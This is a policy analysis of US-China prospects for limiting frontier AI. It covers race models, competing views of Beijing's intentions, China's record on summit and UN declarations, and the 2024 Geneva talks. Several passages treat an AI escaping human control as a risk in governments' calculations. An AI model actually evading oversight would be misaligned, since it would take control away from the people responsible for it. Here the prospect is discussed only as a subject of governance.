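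Now make hurried AI more dangerous, with *c* at 4:

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Washington races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now earns 4, less than the 6 from joint restraint. If the rival races, racing is still better, earning 2 rather than 0. This is an assurance game (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game), in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, and which one results depends on what each government believes about the other.

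The boundary between the two games lies where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra prize that a country can expect from racing, which here is 0.25 × 8, or 2. Racing gains a country 2 whatever its rival does. Holding back saves it *c*, but only if the rival holds back too, since one racer is enough to bring on the danger. So if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when *p* × *c* is more than 2. If *c* is 4, *p* has to exceed one half, and if *c* is 20, it has to exceed one tenth. If *c* is 1, racing is better even when the rival is certain to hold back.

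A government therefore moves from the dilemma to the assurance game if it comes to think that hurried AI is more dangerous, that being first matters less, or that racing adds less to its chance of being first. Verification raises *p*, which helps only a government already in the assurance game.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Each country earns something along the way and can punish a rival that speeds up by speeding up itself. If AGI is unlikely in any one round, that threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. This requires that both countries earn more along the way when both hold back than when both race, which may not be true if hurried models sell better than careful ones. The threat also works only if each side can see that the other has sped up, so in the repeated version verification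 matters in both games.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes another RAND model, in which both countries sabotage each other if the game is played once. Repeated play makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. A danger that accumulates and threatens both sides could create conditions for cooperation, which is the same role that *c* plays.

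Abraham and colleagues give both countries identical payoffs and beliefs, a simplification they acknowledge and one that matters a good deal for China. A government that cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about inventing it may think *B* nearly as good as *A*, so it would lose little by restraint. But if it also doubts that AGI is coming, it may put *c* close to zero. And because China is behind, America would probably reach AGI first if both sides kept a steady pace. Beijing would therefore want a limit that stops the leader, not just an agreement that both proceed carefully.

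### The refusal view

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner explains why he calls a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a lead of months might be enough. In the RAND model, an advantage that large makes *A* − *B* enormous, so racing is the better choice even when *c* is large. Aschenbrenner lists many reasons to fear the Chinese Communist Party but writes that he does not know its intentions, and his case against a treaty does not depend on them.

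The argument rests instead on timing. Governments that do not believe in AGI will not sign a treaty about it. By the time both governments believe in it enough to take the danger seriously, they will also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so a treaty will seem too risky to keep.

Aschenbrenner supports this with a comparison to nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more gained very little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a limit on AI would be just as unstable. He adds that governments have struggled with climate treaties, which look like a much easier problem.

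His argument is strongest if the race is close and a side that cheats can win quickly. If the step from AGI to superintelligence took years, or needed datacentres too large to hide, the other side would have time to notice and respond, and a cap on training would look more like the treaties of the 1980s. The temptation to cheat would be as strong in Washington as in Beijing, so by his argument China has as much reason to distrust a treaty as the United States does.

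Bill Drexel writes more directly about China in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), where he rates the potential for cooperation between the United States and China in four areas. He rates it as negligible on the use of AI for state power, including surveillance and censorship, low on the norms of warfare and the ethics of genetic engineering, and medium-low on catastrophic risks. He blames Beijing's "diplomatic intransigence" and concludes that America should extend its lead as far as it can, because near-equality with an uncooperative rival would set off a race to the bottom. He also considers China's weak safety culture the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, despite the country's regulations. Getting other countries to adopt American systems might therefore do more for safety than a limited agreement with Beijing.

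Limits on frontier AI would come under catastrophic risks, the area where Drexel sees the most room. His lower ratings are for subjects on which the two political systems have different aims. A government can refuse to compromise on surveillance and still fear an AI that nobody controls. Drexel wants American diplomacy to continue on military AI, nuclear command and, more discreetly, AI safety, though he expects little from it.

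*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China is keen on AI arms control for two bad reasons. They think China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and that it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while Party members would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

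Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector visiting the building could not tell the difference. This is a good objection to banning particular uses of AI, but a weaker one to capping the computing power used in training. They instead want Washington to use export controls to deny China advanced chips, including those already in circulation, though they admit that smugglers now evade those controls. If Washington could track chips well enough to do that, it would have part of what it needs to check a cap.

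Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe state the difficulty more carefully in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear programmes need visible facilities with few other uses, but civilian and military AI are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms control "dead zone". They would prefer leading states and companies to make military systems recognisable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. Any government with secrets to protect faces the same problem, so a refusal by Beijing to admit inspectors would not by itself show that it meant to cheat.

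### The willingness view

Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In an August 2025 article for Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, he rejects the premise of an argument he finds throughout American policy and technology circles, that American regulation would only hand China the lead because China does not care about AI safety. *Chinese AI*, a long interview with him on The Cognitive Revolution, covers China's rules on testing models before release and possible forms of cooperation, including shared red lines and emergency protocols. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) doubts the other half of the American argument. American AI companies often say that China forces them to race, but she thinks the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another.

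Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke deny that China is racing towards AGI and report "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks" in China. According to their article in The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and it is unclear whether the top leaders even want it. They cite a 2024 Party resolution that called for an AI safety oversight system. They also blame Western decisions for part of the lack of cooperation. Chinese institutions were not included in the international network of AI safety institutes, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

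A government that does not expect AGI gives up little by renouncing it, but its present attitude is then a poor guide to what it would do once it changed its mind. Aschenbrenner's timing argument applies fully here. The willingness view holds up against it only if Beijing has a reason for restraint that grows stronger as AGI comes closer.

The Communist Party could accept limits because it wants to survive. An AI that nobody can control would take power away from the Party as surely as from anyone else, so the Party would stop a Chinese company from building one, with or without a treaty. It would then want Washington to stop American companies too, because a runaway system built in California would also threaten Beijing.

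In the basic RAND model, a country gains nothing by holding back while its rival races, since it bears the full cost *c* anyway. The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one, a possibility Abraham and colleagues leave for future work. Suppose each country loses 4 if one races and 7 if both do. Against a racing rival, holding back still earns 0, but racing now earns −1. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so each government would limit its developers without asking for anything in return.

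This argument requires Chinese leaders to believe that the system would escape their control. Leaders who trust their own engineers to control it would see only a powerful tool for governing. The American government does not want to lose power to a machine either, yet that has not led it to stop American companies from racing. Either the fear is still too weak in both governments, or each believes that its own developers will keep the system under control.

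*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If so, a state about to lose the race has good reason to attack the leader's datacentres. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it slipped out of control. Even if it stayed under control, the people who ran it would have enough power to end democracy at home. So whatever makes *A* − *B* large makes *c* large as well. The paper concludes that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and that both countries would accept limits they could verify.

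They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe believe the opposite, though the two pairs may have different kinds of project in mind. A secret military programme in its own desert compound would be easy to tell apart from commercial AI, but a company pursuing superintelligence in the same datacentres that serve its customers would not be.

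Chinese institutions describe their government as open to dialogue. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, points to China's policy documents and to unofficial meetings of Chinese and American experts that continued through years of rising tension. *China US launch AI dialogue*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, summarises Chinese authors who warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and who think that only China and the United States can lead the world towards governing it. But openness to dialogue is the first of the five levels of commitment, and falls far short of admitting inspectors.

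The willingness view also depends on an equal offer, and nobody made one in Geneva. Before the talks, a senior American official said they would not seek "any particular deliverables", Han reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (South China Morning Post, May 2024). Two years later, before the presidents met in Beijing, an American official was still speaking only of opening "a channel of communication", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Because Washington did not propose a limit, these talks do not show whether Beijing would have accepted one.

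### The selective view

Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Han that China has two motives for taking part in AI talks. It believes the talks can give it insight and influence, even if Washington will not develop AI with it, and it wants to be seen as a responsible leader in international governance. Attending satisfies both motives, but neither gives China a reason to slow down its laboratories. A government with these motives would therefore attend readily, sign general principles and lose interest as the proposed terms became more binding.

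Washington had similar motives. An American official told Han that engaging seriously with China would make the United States more credible with the rest of the world. Former officials in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, recommend talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Such motives are normal in diplomacy and do not rule out a real agreement.

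Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, takes a harsher line. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He puts China about eight months behind the United States and expects it to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He thinks its leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with a dangerous model. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

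McGuire also argues from history that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. China's leaders have had no such scare. Rather than wait for one, he proposes a dialogue limited to safety, together with export controls tight enough to extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, if China feared American systems and saw no hope of catching up, it would want limits on them badly enough to accept and keep limits of its own.

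By that account, Beijing's refusal is a response to its circumstances, which puts McGuire somewhere between the refusal and selective views. His remedy might fail on the American side. The further ahead Washington was, the more it would give up under a mutual limit, and it might no longer want the agreement that its lead had made possible. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, Washington turns Beijing away for that reason. Tighter controls might also convince Beijing that Washington wanted to keep it weak, which is how Chinese strategists already explain arms control.

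ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* contrasts negotiators who have had to extract agreements from Beijing with AI safety advocates, some of whom envisage a pause in AI training by 2029. Sceptical former officials expect Beijing to argue that China is behind and that American controls are holding it back, so it can hardly discuss slowing down until Washington lifts them. The first two points are true, which makes the argument difficult to dismiss, and a delegation could repeat it for years without accepting or refusing a limit.

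Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says Washington was right to reject a trade of chips for safety commitments in 2024 and should reject one again. He agrees with McGuire that the Chinese side came to Geneva to get export controls lifted, but he thinks Chinese attitudes have changed since. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Singer, who runs unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, would begin with a modest step, such as comparing methods of testing models.

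The selective view can easily fit any outcome. If China signs a text, the view's holders can say that the text required little or helped China's image, and if China declines, they can say that it required a lot. The view can be tested only if they decide beforehand which commitments require little of China.

### Where the views part

The record offers four points on which the views expect different things.

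| | Refusal view | Willingness view | Selective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China's signatures cost it | Nothing, or Beijing breaks its word once they cost something | Something real, when others accept the same terms | Little; Beijing drops out when a text affects what it wants to build |
| Why the 2024 talks stalled | Beijing would not offer a limit on any terms | Curable causes, such as the wrong delegations or low urgency | Washington would not discuss export controls |
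| What the nuclear statement conceded | Nothing that China had planned to do | A principle its leaders had been reluctant to state, as a first step | Very little, in return for standing |
| Whether Beijing limits its own developers | It controls what models say, not how powerful they become | It restrains dangerous capabilities even without a treaty | It restrains developers where the Party gains, but not where that would slow catching up |

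China's signatures on general declarations are poor evidence, because all three views allow for them. A promise that required China to give up something significant would be better evidence, but proponents of the refusal view disagree about whether China would sign one. Drexel's account of an intransigent Beijing implies that it would not. Dodge and Hochberg expect it to sign gladly and cheat, so for them only its conduct afterwards would be evidence. A refusal to sign something that required little of China would be hard to explain under any of the views, though the selective view could explain it if the text was an American project that gave China no influence.

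McGuire and Singer both describe American technical experts at Geneva facing Chinese diplomats who wanted to talk about chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between political and technical delegations, and want both countries to send senior officials together with experts. The willingness view implies that this mismatch was the only obstacle, so better delegations would produce results even with export controls off the agenda. If the selective view is right, Chinese experts would come and still ask about chips, and an offer of chips would lead to serious negotiation. If the refusal view is right, Beijing would take the chips and still not accept a limit.

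Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, grants in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the nuclear statement of November 2024 may sound like an easy thing to agree on. But six months before the statement, Zhao had told Han that Chinese experts supported keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. If Zhao was right, Xi conceded something by endorsing the statement, even if only by ending his usual silence on the subject. The views differ more sharply over what should come next. Those who hold the willingness view expect similar pledges about other dangerous uses of AI. McGuire thinks the nuclear pledge was sensible but expects no others like it, because he can think of no other military use of AI that both governments would give up.

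How China treats its own developers is the hardest test of the argument that the Party would limit AI to protect its own survival. If no ruling party would tolerate an AI it could not control, Beijing should restrain its laboratories as their models grow more capable, even while American companies are still racing. The argument would be supported by a rule that holds back a Chinese model because it is too dangerous, at a time when releasing it would help China catch up. Rules about political content would not count, since all three views expect them.

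## What China signed at the AI summits and the United Nations

China's signatures on general declarations are consistent with all three views, so the texts it did not sign are more useful for distinguishing between them, especially when other governments at the same meeting signed. Between November 2023 and August 2025, the AI summits and the UN General Assembly produced eight main texts on civilian AI. Four were mostly about the dangers of advanced systems, and China signed one of them. The other four were mostly about sharing the benefits of AI or where countries should discuss it, and China backed all four.

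### Bletchley, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised him for it. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Wu shared the stage at the opening session with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department had tightened its controls on chip sales to China two weeks earlier. He defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits, and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Drexel, of CNAS, took the remark about rights as an allusion to the chip controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

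That day 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It contains the strongest language about frontier AI that China endorsed in any of the eight texts. The signatories accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They expect the danger to come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and worry especially about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

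Their promises are much vaguer. They agree to identify shared risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and adopt domestic policies to address them, "collaborating as appropriate" and allowing for different national circumstances. They "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure and control dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no threshold, deadline or duty to report, so it would be hard to show that any signatory had broken it. It belongs at the second level of commitment, which is signing general principles.

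The second day came closer to the fourth level, limiting one's own developers. A smaller group agreed that governments should ensure that outsiders test frontier models built in their countries, before and after release, and should share the results where safe. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten American or European companies as participants, but not China.

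It is not clear that China refused to join the testing plan. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's science ministry said Wu had attended the second day's meeting, although Britain did not list China among the participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the plan. But the day before, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. The plan also describes governments working with others that have "aligned interests". China cannot fairly be criticised for not signing when its hosts had publicly questioned whether it should attend.

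China took part in one practical project, a scientific report on frontier AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries at the summit welcomed the report, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and an advisory panel drawn from participating countries. Participants also suggested stricter measures, such as presuming a model dangerous until its makers prove it safe, or having governments test models during training. They left these for later summits, and nobody at Bletchley asked China to accept a limit.

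### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit, which produced two government texts and one set of company promises. The signatories and China's position differed across the three documents.

Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it with the ministers' text. The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union, the same governments that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley. They called for protecting "democratic values", supported the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and said they wanted a network of AI safety institutes among "key partners". China did not sign, and probably no one expected it to.

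The ministerial statement of 22 May is a better test because many more governments joined it. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed, among them India, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Kenya. China took part in that day's discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, but it did not sign, as The Independent also reported. Of the twenty governments on the official list of participants, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), only China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul either, but they are not on the list.

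British officials praised China's participation but did not say why it had not signed the statement. Comparing the statement with texts that China did accept rules out some possible reasons. Beijing probably did not object to the references to human rights, because the Bletchley Declaration and a UN resolution that China had sponsored two months earlier both mention human rights. The ministers also worried about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or that escapes human oversight, but China had already accepted general language on biotechnology and on control.

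The ministers went further than Bletchley in three ways. They recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models built in their countries. They planned to work with companies and others to identify thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also gave AI safety institutes a leading part in the work, when China had no such institute and was outside the planned network.

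The selective view explains the first two points most easily. Beijing signed while the language was general and stopped when ministers began to discuss who would test its companies' models and where the danger line should be. The willingness view can reasonably be defended on the third point, because Western governments had designed the institutions among themselves and Beijing would have been endorsing something it had no part in. Both explanations may be true. Either way, signing would have committed China to little, since the ministers bound themselves only to plans and ambitions. Seoul therefore counts against the argument that China will sign anything that requires nothing of it.

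Sixteen developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, pledged to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. No government signed the pledge, so Zhipu's signature does not commit Beijing.

### Paris, February 2025

The positions reversed at the third summit, where China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain did not. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60 signatories, though other counts are slightly higher or lower.

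France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited people from more than 100 countries to discuss investment, jobs, energy and access to AI for poorer nations. The statement has six numbered paragraphs, and only one is mainly about safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". They do not mention catastrophe, biological weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then. The practical measures are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs.

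London and Washington had nearly opposite objections. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry. He also warned other countries that relying on AI from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

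The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries to reject the text as too vague. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. The two sides disagreed about whether the French had chosen the right subject, but on either view, signing did not require a government to say or do anything about frontier AI. Signing also let China appear cooperative on a day when its main rival refused, one of the two motives Tong Zhao attributed to China before the Geneva talks.

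China's signature on the Paris statement is therefore poor evidence that it had become keener on AI safety than the United States. The signature would have been surprising and significant if the statement had included the Seoul language on thresholds and outside testing. Britain's refusal to sign is equally poor evidence that it opposed limits, since it said it wanted more on security.

### The General Assembly

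China and the United States each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and each sponsored the other's. The American one came first, on 21 March. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, had worked since December to win China's support, and American diplomats accepted comments and changes from 120 countries, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The UN General Assembly's record of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists China as an additional sponsor.

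The resolution covers only non-military AI and is mainly about using it for economic development. General Assembly members also encourage one another to support pre-release testing of AI systems, incident reporting and human oversight. The risks they list include discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". They do not warn of catastrophe, although the Bletchley signatories had done so four months earlier.

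One paragraph calls on every member to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China uses computer vision to watch its own population, and Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, had already told Henshall that this was somewhat at odds with the values Beijing endorses abroad. China would probably have refused to sponsor the paragraph if it had any force. Among these texts, it is the clearest case of Beijing supporting words that its conduct contradicts, and supporters of the refusal view can fairly cite it.

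The Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, according to the UN General Assembly's record. In it, member states ask richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure, finance and technology, the last "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution leaves out military uses and contains little about danger beyond a general acknowledgement that misuse or poor safeguards could pose risks. Bloomberg (2024) called it "largely symbolic".

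Washington's sponsorship was just as much at odds with its own policy. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their help with the resolution and used that phrase against the Treasury's rule in the same press conference. Because the resolutions are not binding, the United States could sponsor this one despite the planned investment restrictions, just as China could sponsor a text on human rights that it did not live up to.

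In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts are to publish an annual assessment of AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and governments discuss policy at the dialogue. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, supported the text and asked for sovereignty, equity and help for poorer countries. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution and was the only country to oppose it, so it could have forced a vote on the AI resolution too, but it did not.

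The United States did object six months later, in February 2026, when the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against, according to the United Nations. China voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. Supporting the panel commits China to little, since the panel's members can assess the evidence but cannot inspect a laboratory. The American vote suggests that Washington was unwilling to accept even the first level of commitment at the UN, though it could still talk to Beijing directly.

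### What Beijing proposes when it holds the pen

Texts that China wrote alone show its preferences more directly than texts that Britain or France drafted. China published the Global AI Governance Initiative on 20 October 2023, three days after the new American chip controls and twelve days before Bletchley. The initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control and for governments to test and assess systems according to their risk. It opposes exclusive blocs and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use for sanctions and export controls. It also supports creating an international AI body under the United Nations.

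Beijing wrote the passage on human control before any Western government asked it to sign something similar, so it is less likely that Wu accepted the Bletchley wording on control only to please the hosts. But the initiative also links safety to a complaint about chips, and anyone who used it as a basis for negotiation would have to deal with both.

China's July resolution at the General Assembly kept only part of the initiative. A Chinese newspaper article, Li (2024), *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, presents the resolution as an expression of the initiative's core principles. The resolution does share the initiative's concern for developing countries and its objection to barriers, but it leaves out human control and testing by risk level. Fu offered an innocent explanation, that the American resolution was the general one and the Chinese one was about building capacity.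 A resolution about training and technology also brings China more support among developing countries than one about dangerous models would.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, has similar priorities. Most of it concerns infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy and technical standards. A section on safety proposes risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, and sharing information about threats. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

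The international AI organisation that China proposed in 2025 would coordinate development and rules and help poorer countries gain access to AI. Beijing did not suggest that it should inspect datacentres, as inspectors do chemical plants, or cap the training of models. As proposed, it would be another forum for talks and agreed principles, with China as host. The proposal fits the selective view well. It does not count strongly against the willingness view, because a government that wanted a real limit on frontier AI would raise it with Washington before raising it with a hundred countries that build no frontier models.

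### What the signatures cost

| Text | China | United States | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 2 |
| Bletchley testing plan, November 2023 | Not a party | Joined | 2, with plans towards 4 |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Sponsored | Led | 2 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Not a party | Signed | 2 |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | 2, with plans towards 4 |
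| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Led | Sponsored | 2 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Refused | 2 |
| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Joined consensus | Let it pass | 1 |

One reason not to read much into China's column is that none of these texts is binding. A government trying to build the most powerful AI it could as quickly as possible might have signed all five that China backed without changing its plans. Because the texts are not binding, they also offer almost no way to catch China cheating. Dodge and Hochberg predict that Beijing would sign a treaty and evade it, but a promise to collaborate "as appropriate" is too vague to evade.

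On one reading, China said more about the danger of AI in the Bletchley Declaration than it would have said out of politeness alone. It did not have to endorse the idea that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Sunak had taken political risks to bring China to the summit, which gave its diplomats some power to ask for milder wording. They could also have attended and declined to sign, as they did in Seoul. When China drafted its own UN resolution eight months later, it used nothing so strong.

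Signing also had a small downside for Beijing. American officials justify chip controls partly by saying that advanced AI is dangerous, and the controls are a little easier to defend when a rival agrees. Signing also gave Chinese scientists an official text to quote when they argue for caution at home. Several of them, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, had joined a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI a few days before the summit. Drexel told Henshall that officials might have approved this in advance because they were worried about the risks, but he also thought that joining the discussion might bring Beijing other benefits, such as time to work on its own AI.

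Signing also gave Wu a platform to criticise the chip controls, and gave China a place among the countries that would shape the debate on AI risk. Like McGuire, Drexel thought that a China with no hope of keeping up might push for international limits, if only to slow the Americans. A government with that motive would sign the same declaration as one that really feared a catastrophe. The declaration is therefore fair evidence that Beijing does not dismiss frontier risk as a Western invention, but very weak evidence that it would slow its own laboratories because of that risk.

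Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative drew a more hopeful lesson from Bletchley. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries when they agreed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and he thought Washington and Beijing could also cooperate on shared interests. The comparison gives limited support for that view, because the 1968 treaty mostly restrained other countries. A similar AI treaty might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and small states while leaving both powers free to race.

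American signatures warrant as much suspicion as Chinese ones. Washington joined all four texts on the dangers of advanced AI, on paper a much better record than China's, but all four date from the Biden administration and were no more binding on the United States than Bletchley was on China. The most specific promise, made in Seoul in May 2024, was to work on thresholds in time for the French summit. By the time of that summit, in February 2025, Donald Trump was president, and his vice-president came to Paris to argue against regulation. The American position changed over time, whereas China's depended on the subject of the text. An observer in Beijing who applied the refusal view to Washington would find plenty to support it.

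## Whether the Geneva talks of 2024 showed refusal or low urgency

At the summits, Beijing responded to texts that other governments had drafted for a large audience. In direct talks with Washington, either government could make a specific proposal that the other would have to answer. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to open a channel for such talks. They used it once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then left it idle for two years. Sceptics often cite the Geneva meeting as proof that Beijing will not bargain over AI. The Americans who have described the meeting broadly agree on what the Chinese delegation did but disagree about why.

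### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after Biden's administration had tightened its controls on chip sales to China. They still agreed that experts from both governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*.

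The meeting took six months to arrange. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in Geneva. Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

The White House then published its account, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania posted China's on WeChat. Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account.

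| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | The same two, with Yang Tao of the foreign ministry as co-chair |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk | Risks, global governance and the use of AI for development |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |
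| Wider governance | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations in the lead |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents had agreed |

The American account included the accusation that China had misused AI but not China's protest against export controls, while the Chinese account included only the protest. Both governments called the exchange constructive. Neither mentioned loss of control, AGI or a proposed limit, and neither gave a date for a second round. Geopolitechs concluded that the two sides had reached very limited consensus and no material outcome.

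The choice of leaders suggests that the two governments expected different kinds of meeting. The American leaders, Chhabra and Center, both worked on technology, while their Chinese counterpart, Yang, worked on relations with America. The US Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, also attended, and a Chinese diplomat responsible for relations with Washington would almost certainly have raised those controls during a day of talks.

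### What the participants remembered

Two years later, four people who had attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. The May 2026 article *MAD problem* gives a harsher account from people familiar with the talks, in which China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

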